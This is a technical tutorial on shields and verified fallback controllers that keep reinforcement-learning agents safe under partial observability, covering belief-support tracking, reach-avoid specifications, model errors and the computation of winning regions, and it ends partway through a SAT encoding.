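# Shielding under partial observability and run-time switching between a learned policy and a verified fallback

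## What shields and fallback policies do

Shields and fallback policies are safeguards for machines that have learned their behaviour by trial and error. At each step, a shield limits the machine's controller to a set of actions that excludes those that could lead to harm. A fallback policy is a simpler controller with a known safety record or proof. A switch gives it control of the machine when the learned controller stops being trustworthy, and may return control later. The main attraction of both safeguards is that nobody has to prove the learned controller safe. That controller is usually a neural network, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that such networks are often too complex for a rigorous guarantee.

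Shields and fallback policies are simplest when the sensors capture everything that matters about the machine and its surroundings. Sensors often miss some of this information, which causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

### Policies and trial and error

A policy is a rule that chooses an agent's next action from what the agent has observed so far. The agent could be a robot, a drone's autopilot, or a program that sets a valve. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives an observation and a reward (a number that scores the step) after each action. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Below, a "learned policy" means a policy trained this way, which performs well but which no one has proved safe.

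The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. In an MDP, the agent sees the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives only an observation, and several states may produce the same one. For example, an MDP can model a drone that knows its own position and the position of every other aircraft, but a drone in fog that can't detect them all requires a POMDP.

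Trial and error is dangerous because the algorithm has no information about what an action does until the agent has tried it. The agent must therefore sometimes take actions other than the best one known, often at random, and some of these will do harm. In a board game the harm is only a lost game, but on a road it can be an accident. A penalty for accidents does not solve this, since the agent has to have an accident before the penalty can change the policy. The danger also continues after training. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, found that trained agents without a shield still behaved unsafely at times.

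### Shields: masking and correcting

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains shielding with the example of a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second; between 0 and 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent tries to save energy, and has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. One can compute a shield without any learning, using only the tank's limits, the flow rates and the valve rule.

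That shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so from 94 litres, with nobody drawing water, the tank could reach its limit before the valve may close again. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level is at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain away before a closed valve may open again. The shield allows an action only if the agent can avoid unsafe states from then on, whatever the environment does next. It therefore blocks opening the valve at 94 litres, even though that level is itself safe. Every action that passes this test remains available, a property that Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference.

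Some systems cannot rule out harm altogether, and for these a shield can work with a limit on risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of harm if the agent takes that action and afterwards behaves as safely as it can. In state *s* the shield then allows the set

{ *a* : risk(*s*, *a*) ≤ δ },

where δ is a threshold that the user picks.

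A designer can place the shield before or after the agent chooses an action. A shield placed before the choice, called a mask or "pre-shield", gives the agent a list of allowed actions, and the learned policy makes the final choice from that list. The learning algorithm has to accept such a list. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey article, notes that several common algorithms have masked versions, and that masking can be hard to add to an algorithm that lacks one.

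A "post-shield" checks each action after the agent proposes it, letting the action through if it is safe and replacing it if it isn't. This works with nearly any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the learned policy rates highest, which disturbs the policy's behaviour least. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

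When a shield corrects an agent's action during learning, it can be unclear which action earned the reward. Suppose the agent proposes to accelerate, the shield brakes instead, and a reward arrives. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the proposal to accelerate or crediting it with the reward that braking earned. If the proposal is credited, the agent may well settle on unsafe proposals, since the shield always turns them into safe actions. Punishing unsafe proposals does not guarantee that they disappear, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases. The survey article recommends crediting the reward to braking, the action that was taken.

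With either placement, the shield may reject every action, which is called a deadlock. Pranger and Könighofer's software then allows the least risky actions available. This lets the system continue, but at a higher risk than the user asked for.

Shields and fallback policies rely on a model of what can happen. The model can be small because it needs only the features that affect safety. To keep a delivery drone from hitting buildings, for example, it needs the drone's position and the wind, but not the parcel's destination. The model can also be partial, listing the possible transitions without their probabilities. But it must classify hazardous states correctly, because the shield will let the agent enter any hazardous state that the model treats as harmless. A shield that keeps the system out of every state marked "collision" does not ensure that a camera has recognised the object ahead.

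Pranger and Könighofer say shields have seen little use in reinforcement learning because most people who train agents lack the skills to build such a model, and because there are few tools. Their own tool, Tempest, is the only one they know of that computes shields for environments with chance events. Until they wrote a Python interface for it, users had to copy the tables it produced into their training code themselves.

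### Fallback policies: a second controller in reserve

A fallback scheme has three parts. The learned policy performs the task. The fallback policy is simpler and usually slower or clumsier, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe when started from any of a known set of states. The decision module determines at each step which of the two has control. This is a form of run-time assurance, the general practice of monitoring an unverified controller in use and overriding it when needed.

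The unverified controller can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, which had been on these jets for less than two years, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The recovery did not depend on knowing why the pilot had stopped responding. Similarly, engineers can retrain or replace a neural network used as the primary controller without repeating the safety proof, because the proof does not depend on the network. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

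The scheme also needs a test of whether the trusted policy would still work. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has broken no rule because it has hit nothing, but full braking will not prevent a crash. A fallback policy's recoverable region is the set of states from which that policy keeps the system safe. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the decision module switches to the fallback when the learned policy proposes an action that would take the system out of that region within one time step.

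Shields and fallback schemes differ most in how many policies they consider. A shield allows an action if any policy could keep the system safe afterwards, which requires searching through everything the agent and the environment might do. A fallback scheme avoids this search by checking only one policy, so it sometimes intervenes where a shield would not, for example by braking when the car had room to swerve.

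### When two states look the same

In the examples so far, the shield and the decision module have had access to the true state. Without it, both can fail. Carr and colleagues mention an agent that can switch on a light, which is useful and safe in most situations but dangerous during a gas leak. Suppose a household robot with a camera and no gas sensor enters a dark kitchen. The camera cannot distinguish gas from clean air. A shield that stores a set of allowed actions for each state has two entries for this kitchen, one that includes the light switch and one that does not, and no way to determine which applies.

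A fallback policy can do worse. Suppose it turns on the lights, stops and waits for a person, and engineers have verified it for rooms with clean air. The gas-filled kitchen is outside its recoverable region, but the decision module cannot detect this. If the learned policy starts to misbehave, the module will switch to the fallback, which will turn on the lights and ignite the gas.

A shield can handle partial observability by considering every state the system could be in, given its history. A belief is a probability distribution over these states based on all past actions and observations, such as 99% clean air and 1% gas. The belief support is the set of states with positive probability, which here includes both. If the requirement is that an explosion must never happen, only the support matters, since a 1% chance violates the requirement just as a 90% chance does. Carr and colleagues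 build on this fact, which lets a shield work when the probabilities are unknown, because the list of possible transitions is enough to keep the support up to date.

The kitchen shield then forbids the switch as long as gas is in the support. Suppose that opening the window for ten minutes always clears the room. Afterwards, only clean air remains in the support, so the shield allows the switch without the robot having to determine whether there was a leak.

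Tracking the belief support narrows down which states the system may be in now, but it does not show where an action will lead, so it is not a safeguard by itself. In experiments by Carr and colleagues, agents that received the belief support as an extra input but had no shield still made unsafe choices while learning.

An avoid specification requires only that the system never reach certain bad states, so a robot that stands in the dark forever satisfies it. A reach-avoid specification adds a goal that the system must reach with probability one. This is weaker than a deadline, because if a light switch works on half of all attempts, a robot that keeps pressing it will light the room with probability one, but no fixed number of presses is sure to be enough. The winning region is the set of belief supports from which some policy can meet the specification, and the shield keeps the agent inside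 it. For a reach-avoid specification, this keeps the goal attainable but does not force the agent to reach it. Carr and colleagues show that the agent will still reach the goal if it is "fair", which roughly means that it never permanently gives up on an allowed action in a situation that keeps recurring.

### Two lines of descent

Fallback schemes come from control engineering, where they were first meant for software upgrades rather than learned policies. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let factories upgrade their software without stopping production. They describe a line manager who refused a process improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had brought the whole process down. The usual protection, having several computers vote on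 each output, did not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new code has a bug, the system fails.

Their answer, the Simplex architecture, let new software run the plant while it stayed within its safety limits, with a trusted controller available to take over. In one demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control program and added bugs. The name now covers any design that combines an unverified controller, a trusted controller and a decision module. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes it more generally as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

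Shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves that systems meet a written specification. In 2015, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed automatically turning a specification into a component that enforces it on a reactive system, meaning a program that responds continually to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues, including Bloem, adapted this to reinforcement learning in their 2018 paper with the water tank. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related scheme using a theorem prover.

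Both lines of work began by assuming that the state is fully observable. Sha and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly for the plant, and Alshiekh and colleagues modelled the environment as an MDP. Phan and colleagues, who used a neural network as the unverified controller, kept the assumption. They remark in a footnote that one can typically reconstruct a hidden state from past states and actions, but that the process is error-prone.

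### Handing control over, and back

In the traditional Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, the fallback policy stayed in charge once it took over. For a rover whose fallback policy is to brake as hard as it can, the mission would end at the first alarm. Phan and colleagues therefore let the decision module return control to the learned policy when conditions allow. While the fallback policy drives, the learned policy keeps proposing actions in the background. These are not executed, but a training module uses them to correct the learned policy, with heavy penalties for dangerous proposals.

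Control passes from the learned policy to the fallback policy when the system nears danger, and back when the danger is over. The two switches need different tests. If the module returned control as soon as the alarm stopped, the system could stay at the edge of the recoverable region and switch repeatedly between the two controllers. Phan and colleagues therefore make the condition for returning control to the learned policy stricter than the absence of an alarm.

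## Writing down the requirement, the model and the possible states

To compute a shield for a partially observed system, someone must first write down which outcomes are forbidden, which events are possible, and how observations narrow down the state. The resulting proof is about this model, so if the model leaves out something the real system can do, the system may still do harm even though the proof is valid.

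### Two doors

An agent stands in front of two closed doors. One hides something dangerous and the other leads out. The agent can open either door, or it can listen, which reveals where the danger is.

This is a simplified form of the tiger problem, a common teaching example for POMDPs. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) credits it to Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) and describes a version in which listening is right only 85% of the time, a complication that calls for a limit on risk. In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, the game restarts with a new random placement each time the agent opens a door. A safety requirement is easier to write if the game ends there, because the requirement can then refer to a state in which the harm has happened. *Revelations* (2024) has a version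 of this kind with four states. Call them L (danger behind the left door), R (danger behind the right door), *harm* and *goal*. Each action leads to the following next state:

| Present state | listen | open-left | open-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | harm | goal |
| R | R | goal | harm |
| harm | harm | harm | harm |
| goal | goal | goal | goal |

At the start, the agent sees only two closed doors. If it listens, it hears "left" in state L and "right" in state R. If it opens a door, it sees at once whether it has reached *harm* or *goal*.

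### The model

Formally, a POMDP is a tuple (S, I, Act, P, Z, O, R) with these parts:

- S is a finite set of states, here L, R, *harm* and *goal*.
- I is the initial distribution, which gives the probability of starting in each state. In the example, L and R have positive probability.
- Act is a finite set of actions: listen, open-left and open-right.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′.
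- Z is a finite set of observations: the closed doors, "left", "right", and the sight of harm or of the way out.
- O(z | s′, a) is the probability of observing z after action a has led to s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.

Carr and colleagues let the observation depend on the state alone. The two-door agent learns where the danger is only by listening, so it needs the slightly more general form above, which *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) also uses. *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) shows how to convert the general form into one where each state has exactly one observation. The conversion makes the latest observation part of the state, so that "L, having heard nothing" and "L, having just heard 'left'" become two states. The resulting model is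 larger, with up to |S| × |Z| states.

A partial model omits the numbers in P. One can draw it as a graph, with an arrow from s to s′ for each action that may lead there, which holds the same information as the table above. The shield does not use rewards. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) argues for partial models because exact models take a lot of data or expert knowledge, whereas people often know the limitations that make a system uncertain. In the paper's grid example, a robot that tries to move one square slides a second square 10% of the time. An engineer who knows that the robot can slide, but not how often, can still write the partial model.

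Some actions are available only in some states. For example, a robot can open a door only when it is next to one. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) assumes that states with the same observation have the same available actions. Otherwise the agent could learn something about the state from the list of available actions, and the model would have to include that list as an observation.

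### The requirement

The designer marks two sets of states with no state in common: AVOID, the bad states, and REACH, the goals. A policy π is winning from a belief b if it satisfies both of these conditions:

Pr(the system ever enters AVOID, starting from b and following π) = 0

Pr(the system ever enters REACH, starting from b and following π) = 1

These conditions together form the reach-avoid specification, and the first alone is the avoid specification. In the example, AVOID contains *harm* and REACH contains *goal*.

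Since the agent does not see the state, the designer must also define the two conditions for belief supports. Junges and colleagues count a support as bad if *any* of its states is in AVOID, and as having reached the goal only if *all* of its states are in REACH. A support that contains both *harm* and *goal* is therefore bad.

A reach-avoid specification keeps the agent out of dead ends, states that are harmless in themselves but from which it can no longer reach the goal. In one of Carr and colleagues' test environments, a rover must cross a grid, steer around an obstacle and recharge at stations along the way. If such a rover parks with too little charge to get to any station, it still satisfies an avoid specification that forbids only collisions, but it will never reach its goal. An avoid specification, however, tolerates more errors in the model.

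Carr and colleagues mention that one can also compute shields for requirements that limit the number of steps or the cost. Other tasks need a fixed order, such as visiting room A, then B, then D, without ever entering C. A designer can express this by adding to each state a record of how much of the task the agent has completed, which makes the model larger. In an office-building example used by Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, the model had 120 states when the robot only had to reach D, 276 when it had to visit A, B and D in order and avoid C, and 453 when it had to visit A, B and C in any order.

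### Keeping track of the support

If the probabilities are known, the agent can update its belief with Bayes' rule. After action a and observation z, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(z | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(z | b, a),

where the sum runs over all states s, and the denominator is the total probability of observing z. A sum of non-negative terms is positive exactly when at least one of them is. So s′ has positive probability if it can produce the observation and if at least one state in the old support can lead to it. The rule for the support B follows:

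B′ = { s′ : O(z | s′, a) > 0, and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B }.

The update collects every state that the action could lead to from any state in B, then deletes those that do not fit the observation. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) proves the same rule for games in which an opponent, rather than chance, picks the next state.

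In the two-door example, the support starts as {L, R}. The agent listens, which does not move the danger, so the candidates are still L and R. It hears "left", which is impossible in state R, so the support shrinks to {L}. When the agent then opens the right door, the only candidate is *goal*, and seeing the way out confirms it.

Now suppose that the agent opens the left door at the start, without listening. This leads to *harm* from L and to *goal* from R, so both states are candidates. The agent learns from the observation which one has occurred, but only after opening the door. Before the agent takes an action, a shield must therefore check every support that the action could lead to. Computing the winning region determines which supports are safe and which actions keep the agent among them.

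Supports can also grow. If the danger could change doors and the agent waited after hearing "left", the support would go from {L} back to {L, R}. The agent would have to listen again before opening a door.

The number of possible beliefs is infinite, but a model with n states has only 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty supports. The two-door example has 15, and the agent can encounter only five of them: {L, R}, {L}, {R}, {*harm*} and {*goal*}. The number of possible supports grows exponentially with n, but Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues found that the supports that occur are small in many of their robotics examples.

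### Why the probabilities do not matter

If some sequence of events in the model leads to a bad state, the probability of entering AVOID is positive, because the sequence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which are all positive. If there is no such sequence, the probability is zero. Making a step more or less likely therefore doesn't change whether the model can enter AVOID, unless the step's probability becomes zero.

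The reach condition takes more work. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues consider a policy with a finite memory. Such a policy and the model together form a Markov chain, a system that moves at random among finitely many situations, each consisting of a state and the contents of the policy's memory. Suppose that from every situation that can occur, some path leads to the goal. Because there are finitely many situations, there is a number of steps n within which the goal is always attainable, and a smallest probability p > 0 of attaining it within those n steps. The probability of still not having reached the goal after k rounds of n steps is then at most

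(1 − p)ᵏ,

which approaches zero as k grows. Conversely, if some situation that can occur has no path to the goal, the system will enter it with positive probability and the policy fails. Whether such paths exist depends only on the graph. The size of p affects how long the agent may take: if each round succeeds half the time, one round gives even odds of success, but if it succeeds one time in a thousand, even odds take 693 rounds.

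The same reasoning applies to the initial belief. Junges and colleagues state that if a belief is winning, every other belief with the same support is winning too. This holds only if the requirement specifies probabilities of exactly zero and one. If it allows a 1% risk, whether a belief is winning also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the states.

The argument also assumes the probabilities stay fixed. Suppose a light switch corrodes and works with probability 1/4 on the first press, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/2, so the light stays off forever with probability at least 1/2, even though every press could succeed. A model with one state for "switch off" would give the wrong answer, so the designer would have to include the corrosion in the state.

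The reach guarantee also does not hold against an opponent. In one infinite run, the switch fails at every press. If chance decides with fixed odds, this run has probability zero, so the reach condition can still hold, but a person who wants to keep the robot in the dark can make this run happen every time. Junges and colleagues distinguish almost-sure reaching, which has probability one, from sure reaching, which allows no exceptions. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues note that this distinction disappears for the avoid condition. An avoid shield therefore also protects against an environment that tries to cause harm, as long as the graph includes everything the environment can do.

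### What the graph must contain

Write P for the real transition probabilities and P′ for those of the partial model, whose exact values are irrelevant. Carr and colleagues define two ways in which the model can match the real system. The model is *graph-preserving* if, for all states s and s′ and every action a,

P(s′ | s, a) > 0 if and only if P′(s′ | s, a) > 0.

It *overapproximates* the real transitions if

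P(s′ | s, a) > 0 implies P′(s′ | s, a) > 0.

A graph-preserving model has exactly the same transitions as the real system. An overapproximating model has all of those transitions and may have others. Carr and colleagues prove that a reach-avoid shield computed on a graph-preserving model is also a shield for the real system. An avoid shield computed on an overapproximating model also remains valid for the real system.

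The two specifications differ because the avoid condition must hold on every possible run. If the model contains every real run and no run in the model enters AVOID, then no real run enters AVOID. Extra transitions in the model add runs that never happen, and the shield guards against those too. These transitions may also add states to the tracked support, but they never remove the true state from it.

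The reach condition requires that a path to the goal exist, and a surplus transition can create a path in the model that does not exist in reality. Suppose the room with the two doors also has a cellar, and in the model the cellar's hatch sometimes opens from below. A reach-avoid shield would let the agent climb down, because in the model an agent that keeps trying the hatch gets out with probability one. If the real hatch never opens, the agent stays unharmed, since the avoid half of the guarantee still holds, but it never reaches the goal.

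In the preprint of Carr and colleagues' paper, the sentence before the theorem on avoid shields states the condition backwards, requiring every transition in the partial model to exist in reality. Their definition correctly requires every real transition to appear in the partial model. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu's formula for overapproximation is also reversed, although the sentence after it is correct. A variant of the two-door example shows why the reversed condition fails. Suppose the danger can move across at the last moment, so that opening the right door in state L leads either to *goal* or to *harm*. A model that lists only *goal* contains no false transition and so meets the reversed condition, but its shield would let the agent open the door.

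Both theorems concern only errors in the transitions. They assume that the states, the marking of AVOID and REACH, the possible starting states and the observation function are correct. The assumption about observations is important because the update deletes any state that does not fit an observation. If a sensor reports "left" when the danger is on the right, and the model does not allow for this error, the update deletes the true state.

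Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the knowledge of the dynamics that shields usually require is "seldom met in practice", and they estimate the transitions from samples instead. One sample can prove that a transition exists in the graph, but no number of samples can prove that one is absent, since the next might be the first to show it. The usual remedy is to assume that every real transition has at least some minimum probability, say 1%. Once the samples show with high confidence that the outcomes seen so far have a total probability above 99%, any other outcome can be ruled out with that confidence. If every sample gives the same outcome, their formula requires 368 samples for 95% confidence about a single action in a single state. The samples cannot confirm that the assumed minimum is correct.

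Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also work with MDPs, in which each sample shows the state before and after the action. In a POMDP the states are hidden, so a missing transition is even harder to find. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) assumes the graph is known even in an MDP and learns only the probabilities while the agent explores. The graph for a POMDP will therefore mostly have to come from people who know the system. An engineer who needs only an avoid shield should include any transition that is in doubt.

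### What happens when the graph is wrong

A missing transition is the dangerous error, because it can void the guarantee without any sign. In the kitchen with the possible gas leak, the robot airs the room and the support shrinks to clean air. Suppose a pilot flame can later go out and let gas back in, but the model omits this. The robot has no gas sensor, so every later observation fits clean air and the support doesn't change. The shield then allows the light switch even if gas has returned, and the robot's records look the same as those of a safe run.

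Better observations can expose the same kind of error. Suppose the danger behind the doors can move while the agent listens, but in the model it stays put. The agent hears "left", and the support becomes {L}. It listens again and hears "right". L does not fit this observation, so the update deletes it and the support is empty. The support is the set of states that fit the history, so an empty support means the history is impossible in the model. Since the history did happen, the model's transitions, observations or starting states must be wrong. From then on, the shield has no valid set of allowed actions, so the designer must decide beforehand what the system will do in that case.

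The support may become empty too late to prevent harm. If the danger moves behind the right door only as the agent opens it, every earlier observation fits the model, and the support first becomes empty when the agent observes the harm. A support that never becomes empty is therefore weak evidence that the model is correct.

Surplus transitions restrict the agent unnecessarily. Suppose now that the danger never moves, but a cautious engineer has added the possibility that it switches sides whenever a door opens. In the model, either door may then lead to *harm*, even after the agent has listened. The resulting avoid shield is sound but useless, because it permanently forbids both doors and allows the agent only to listen. If the engineer asks for a reach-avoid shield instead, the computation finds no winning policy from {L, R}, which reveals the error before the agent takes a step.

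## Computing which actions are safe

The designer computes a shield before the agent starts, by turning the model into a graph of belief supports and searching that graph for the winning region.

### A graph of supports

The belief-support MDP has the same actions as the original model, but its states are the original model's belief supports. Action a leads from support B to support B′ if, for some observation z that can follow a, the update rule turns B into B′. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) state this transition rule exactly in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*. The preprint of Junges and colleagues has a looser version, which requires only that some state in B can lead to some state in B′. Taken literally, the looser version also allows supports that no observation could produce, so an implementation should use the exact rule.

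The agent can always work out its support from its own actions and observations, so the new model is fully observable, and the graph algorithms for ordinary MDPs apply to it. Any positive transition probabilities work, and *Revelations* makes all possible outcomes of an action equally likely.

For the two doors, the belief-support MDP has five states that the agent can encounter. {*harm*} and {*goal*} lead only to themselves, and the other three behave as follows:

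| Present support | listen | open-left | open-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| {L, R} | {L} or {R} | {*harm*} or {*goal*} | {*harm*} or {*goal*} |
| {L} | {L} | {*harm*} | {*goal*} |
| {R} | {R} | {*goal*} | {*harm*} |

### Solving the two doors by hand

One can find the winning region for a reach-avoid specification by elimination:

1. Start with every support that contains no bad state.
2. For each remaining support, keep only the actions whose possible next supports all remain too.
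3. Remove every support from which the kept actions do not offer a path to the goal. The path must exist whichever state in the support is the true one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round removes nothing.

In the example, step 1 leaves {L, R}, {L}, {R} and {*goal*}. At {L, R}, step 2 removes the actions of opening either door, since both may lead to {*harm*}, and leaves only listening. At {L} it leaves listening and opening the right door, and at {R} it leaves listening and opening the left door. Step 3 finds that {*goal*} can be reached in one action from {L} and {R} and in two from {L, R}, so it removes nothing, and all four supports are winning.

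If the agent can no longer listen, {L} and {R} are still winning, because each has a door that leads straight to the goal. {L, R} has no action left after step 2, so step 3 removes it. The agent has a winning policy for each of the two states it might be in, but the policies open different doors and it cannot tell which one to follow. A winning region therefore has to be a list of supports, because a list of winning states would contain both L and R and wrongly imply that the agent can get out.

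Zhou and colleagues describe a planning method that makes this mistake. It rewards the agent for entering any state from which a fully informed agent would succeed. In their example, two such states look the same, but the action required in one leads to a dead end if taken in the other. The method therefore treats success as certain at a support from which no policy can guarantee it.

A second round of elimination is necessary when the model has dead ends. Suppose the room again has a cellar, and in the model its hatch never opens from below. The support {cellar} contains no bad state, so it survives step 1, but step 3 removes it because it has no path to the goal. In the next round, step 2 removes the action of climbing down, because it leads to a support that has been removed.

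The following example shows why step 3 needs the condition about the true state. Suppose the agent can wait but cannot listen. If the danger is on the left, a guard sometimes comes and lets the agent out. If it is on the right, no guard ever comes. Waiting leads from {L, R} either to {*goal*} or back to {L, R}, since the guard may still be on the way. In the belief-support MDP, an agent that keeps waiting reaches {*goal*} with probability one. In the original model, it waits forever if the danger is on the right, so {L, R} is not winning. The belief-support MDP gives the wrong result because it treats every wait as a new chance to reach the goal, even though the danger's position is fixed.

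*Revelations* proves that if the agent can reach a goal with probability one in the POMDP, it can also do so in the belief-support MDP. Junges and colleagues state a lemma in the same direction and then treat the two models as equivalent, but the guard example shows that they are not. The path search has to track the hidden state as well as the support. Avoid specifications do not have this problem because they do not require the agent to reach any particular state.

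### Regions that are large enough

Elimination produces the maximal winning region, which contains every winning support. A shield can also work with a smaller region, as long as the agent can stay inside it. Junges and colleagues define two properties to test for.

A region is *deadlock-free* if every support in it has at least one action whose possible next supports all lie in the region. A deadlock-free region is *productive* if such actions also offer a path to the goal from every support in it and, as in step 3, from every state in that support. The region containing only {L} is deadlock-free because the agent can listen forever, but it is not productive unless {*goal*} is added. The region containing only {L, R} is not deadlock-free because listening leads out of it.

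For an avoid specification, any deadlock-free region without bad states will do. A reach-avoid specification needs a productive one.

A region can contain an enormous number of supports, but the shield only has to store the winning supports that are not contained in a larger winning support, because every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning. For example, a policy that wins from {L, R} has to work whether the danger is on the left or on the right, so it also works for an agent that already knows the danger is on the left. With listening, the two-door region has four supports, and {L, R} and {*goal*} represent them all. Junges and colleagues store each of these as a row of bits, one for each state.

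The same idea underlies an older algorithm by Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues for games with imperfect information, which *Alpaga* (2009) implements. The algorithm works backwards from a set of supports to those from which the player can force the game into that set in one round. An action that works from one support also works from any subset of it, so the algorithm needs to keep only sets that do not contain one another (an "antichain"), and it never builds the full graph of supports. An avoid shield can use this method directly because an avoid specification requires the same thing whether chance or an opponent determines the outcomes of actions.

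Once a region W is available, the shield is

shield(B) = { a : every support that a can lead to from B is in W }.

At run time, the shield checks whether every support that an action could lead to is a subset of a stored support. It only needs to look one step ahead because the computation of W already accounted for later steps.

### An agent that listens for ever

At {L}, the two-door shield allows the agent to listen or to open the right door. An agent that always listens stays safe but never gets out. The shield cannot forbid listening for failing to make progress, because listening is the only way to make progress at {L, R} and only delays the agent at {L}.

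Junges and colleagues close this gap with the fairness assumption mentioned earlier. A policy is *fair* if it takes every allowed action infinitely often at every support that recurs infinitely often. They prove that any fair policy that obeys the shield and starts from a winning support meets the whole reach-avoid specification.

The avoid guarantee does not require fairness, because the region contains no bad support and the shield never lets the agent leave it. The reach guarantee holds for any finite-memory policy that gives every allowed action a positive probability. Because the region is productive, such a policy has a path to the goal from every situation that can occur, so it reaches the goal with probability one, as with the Markov chains discussed earlier. The size of the probabilities affects only how long this takes.

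Junges and colleagues say that most reinforcement learning policies are fair because they choose at random among all actions. This is true while an agent is still exploring, but a trained policy that always takes its highest-rated action need not be fair. If that action is listening at {L}, the agent will stay there.

### How hard the computation is

Deciding whether a given support is winning is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that time exponential in the size of the model is always enough and that every algorithm needs exponential time on some models. Elimination is fast relative to the size of the support graph, but that graph can be exponentially larger than the model. One of Junges and colleagues' test models has 65 states and about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports. A winning policy may also need exponential memory.

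If the goal must be reached with a probability of at least 99% instead of one, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether this is possible, or even approximate the best achievable probability, as Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015) recall in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*. The finite list of supports is no longer enough, because such a threshold depends on the full belief.

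The problem is easier for some kinds of model, such as those in *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023), where the agent sees the state but does not know which of several fixed sets of transition rules applies. The two doors fit this description, with one set of rules for danger on the left and another for danger on the right. The problem can be decided in polynomial time for two sets of rules, but is PSPACE-complete for an arbitrary number, which most computer scientists believe to be easier than EXPTIME-complete. According to *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025), if two sets of rules allow the same transitions and differ only in their probabilities, the algorithm can discard one of them.

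For general models, Junges and colleagues tried two ways to avoid the exponential growth. The first compresses the graph of supports with decision diagrams, data structures that store a large set of bit rows by sharing the parts they have in common. Their program writes a compact description of the belief-support MDP, with one bit for each state of the POMDP, and passes it to Storm, a program for checking probabilistic models. This method covers every support, but the compression often fails to keep the graph small. Because it checks only the belief-support MDP, it would also accept {L, R} in the example with the guard. The second method searches for policies in the original model, without using the graph of supports.

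### Searching for a simple policy

The search relies on SAT solvers, which take a logical formula over true-or-false variables and either find values that make it true or prove that none exist. This problem is NP-complete, so solving it can take very long in the worst case, but modern solvers handle many large formulas quickly.

Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies showed how to write "there is a winning policy" as such a formula, provided the policy is memoryless, meaning that it looks only at the latest observation. Junges and colleagues use a slightly modified version. It has three groups of variables:

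- A(z, a) is true if the policy may take action a after observation z.
- C(s) is true if the system can get into state s under the policy.
- P(s, j) is true if the policy offers a path of at most j steps from s to the goal.

The values must satisfy these constraints, where k is a path length that the user sets:

- C(s) holds for every state s in the starting support.
- For every observation z, A(z, a) holds for at least one available action a.
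- C(s) is false for every bad state s.
- If C(s) and A(z, a) hold, where z is the observation in s, then C(s′) holds for every state s′ that a can lead to from s.
- If C(s) holds and s is not a goal, then P(s, k) holds.
- P(s, 0) holds only for goal states. For any other state s and j ≥ 1, P(s, j) holds exactly if some action a that the policy may take in s can lead to a state s′ for which P(s′, j − 1) holds.

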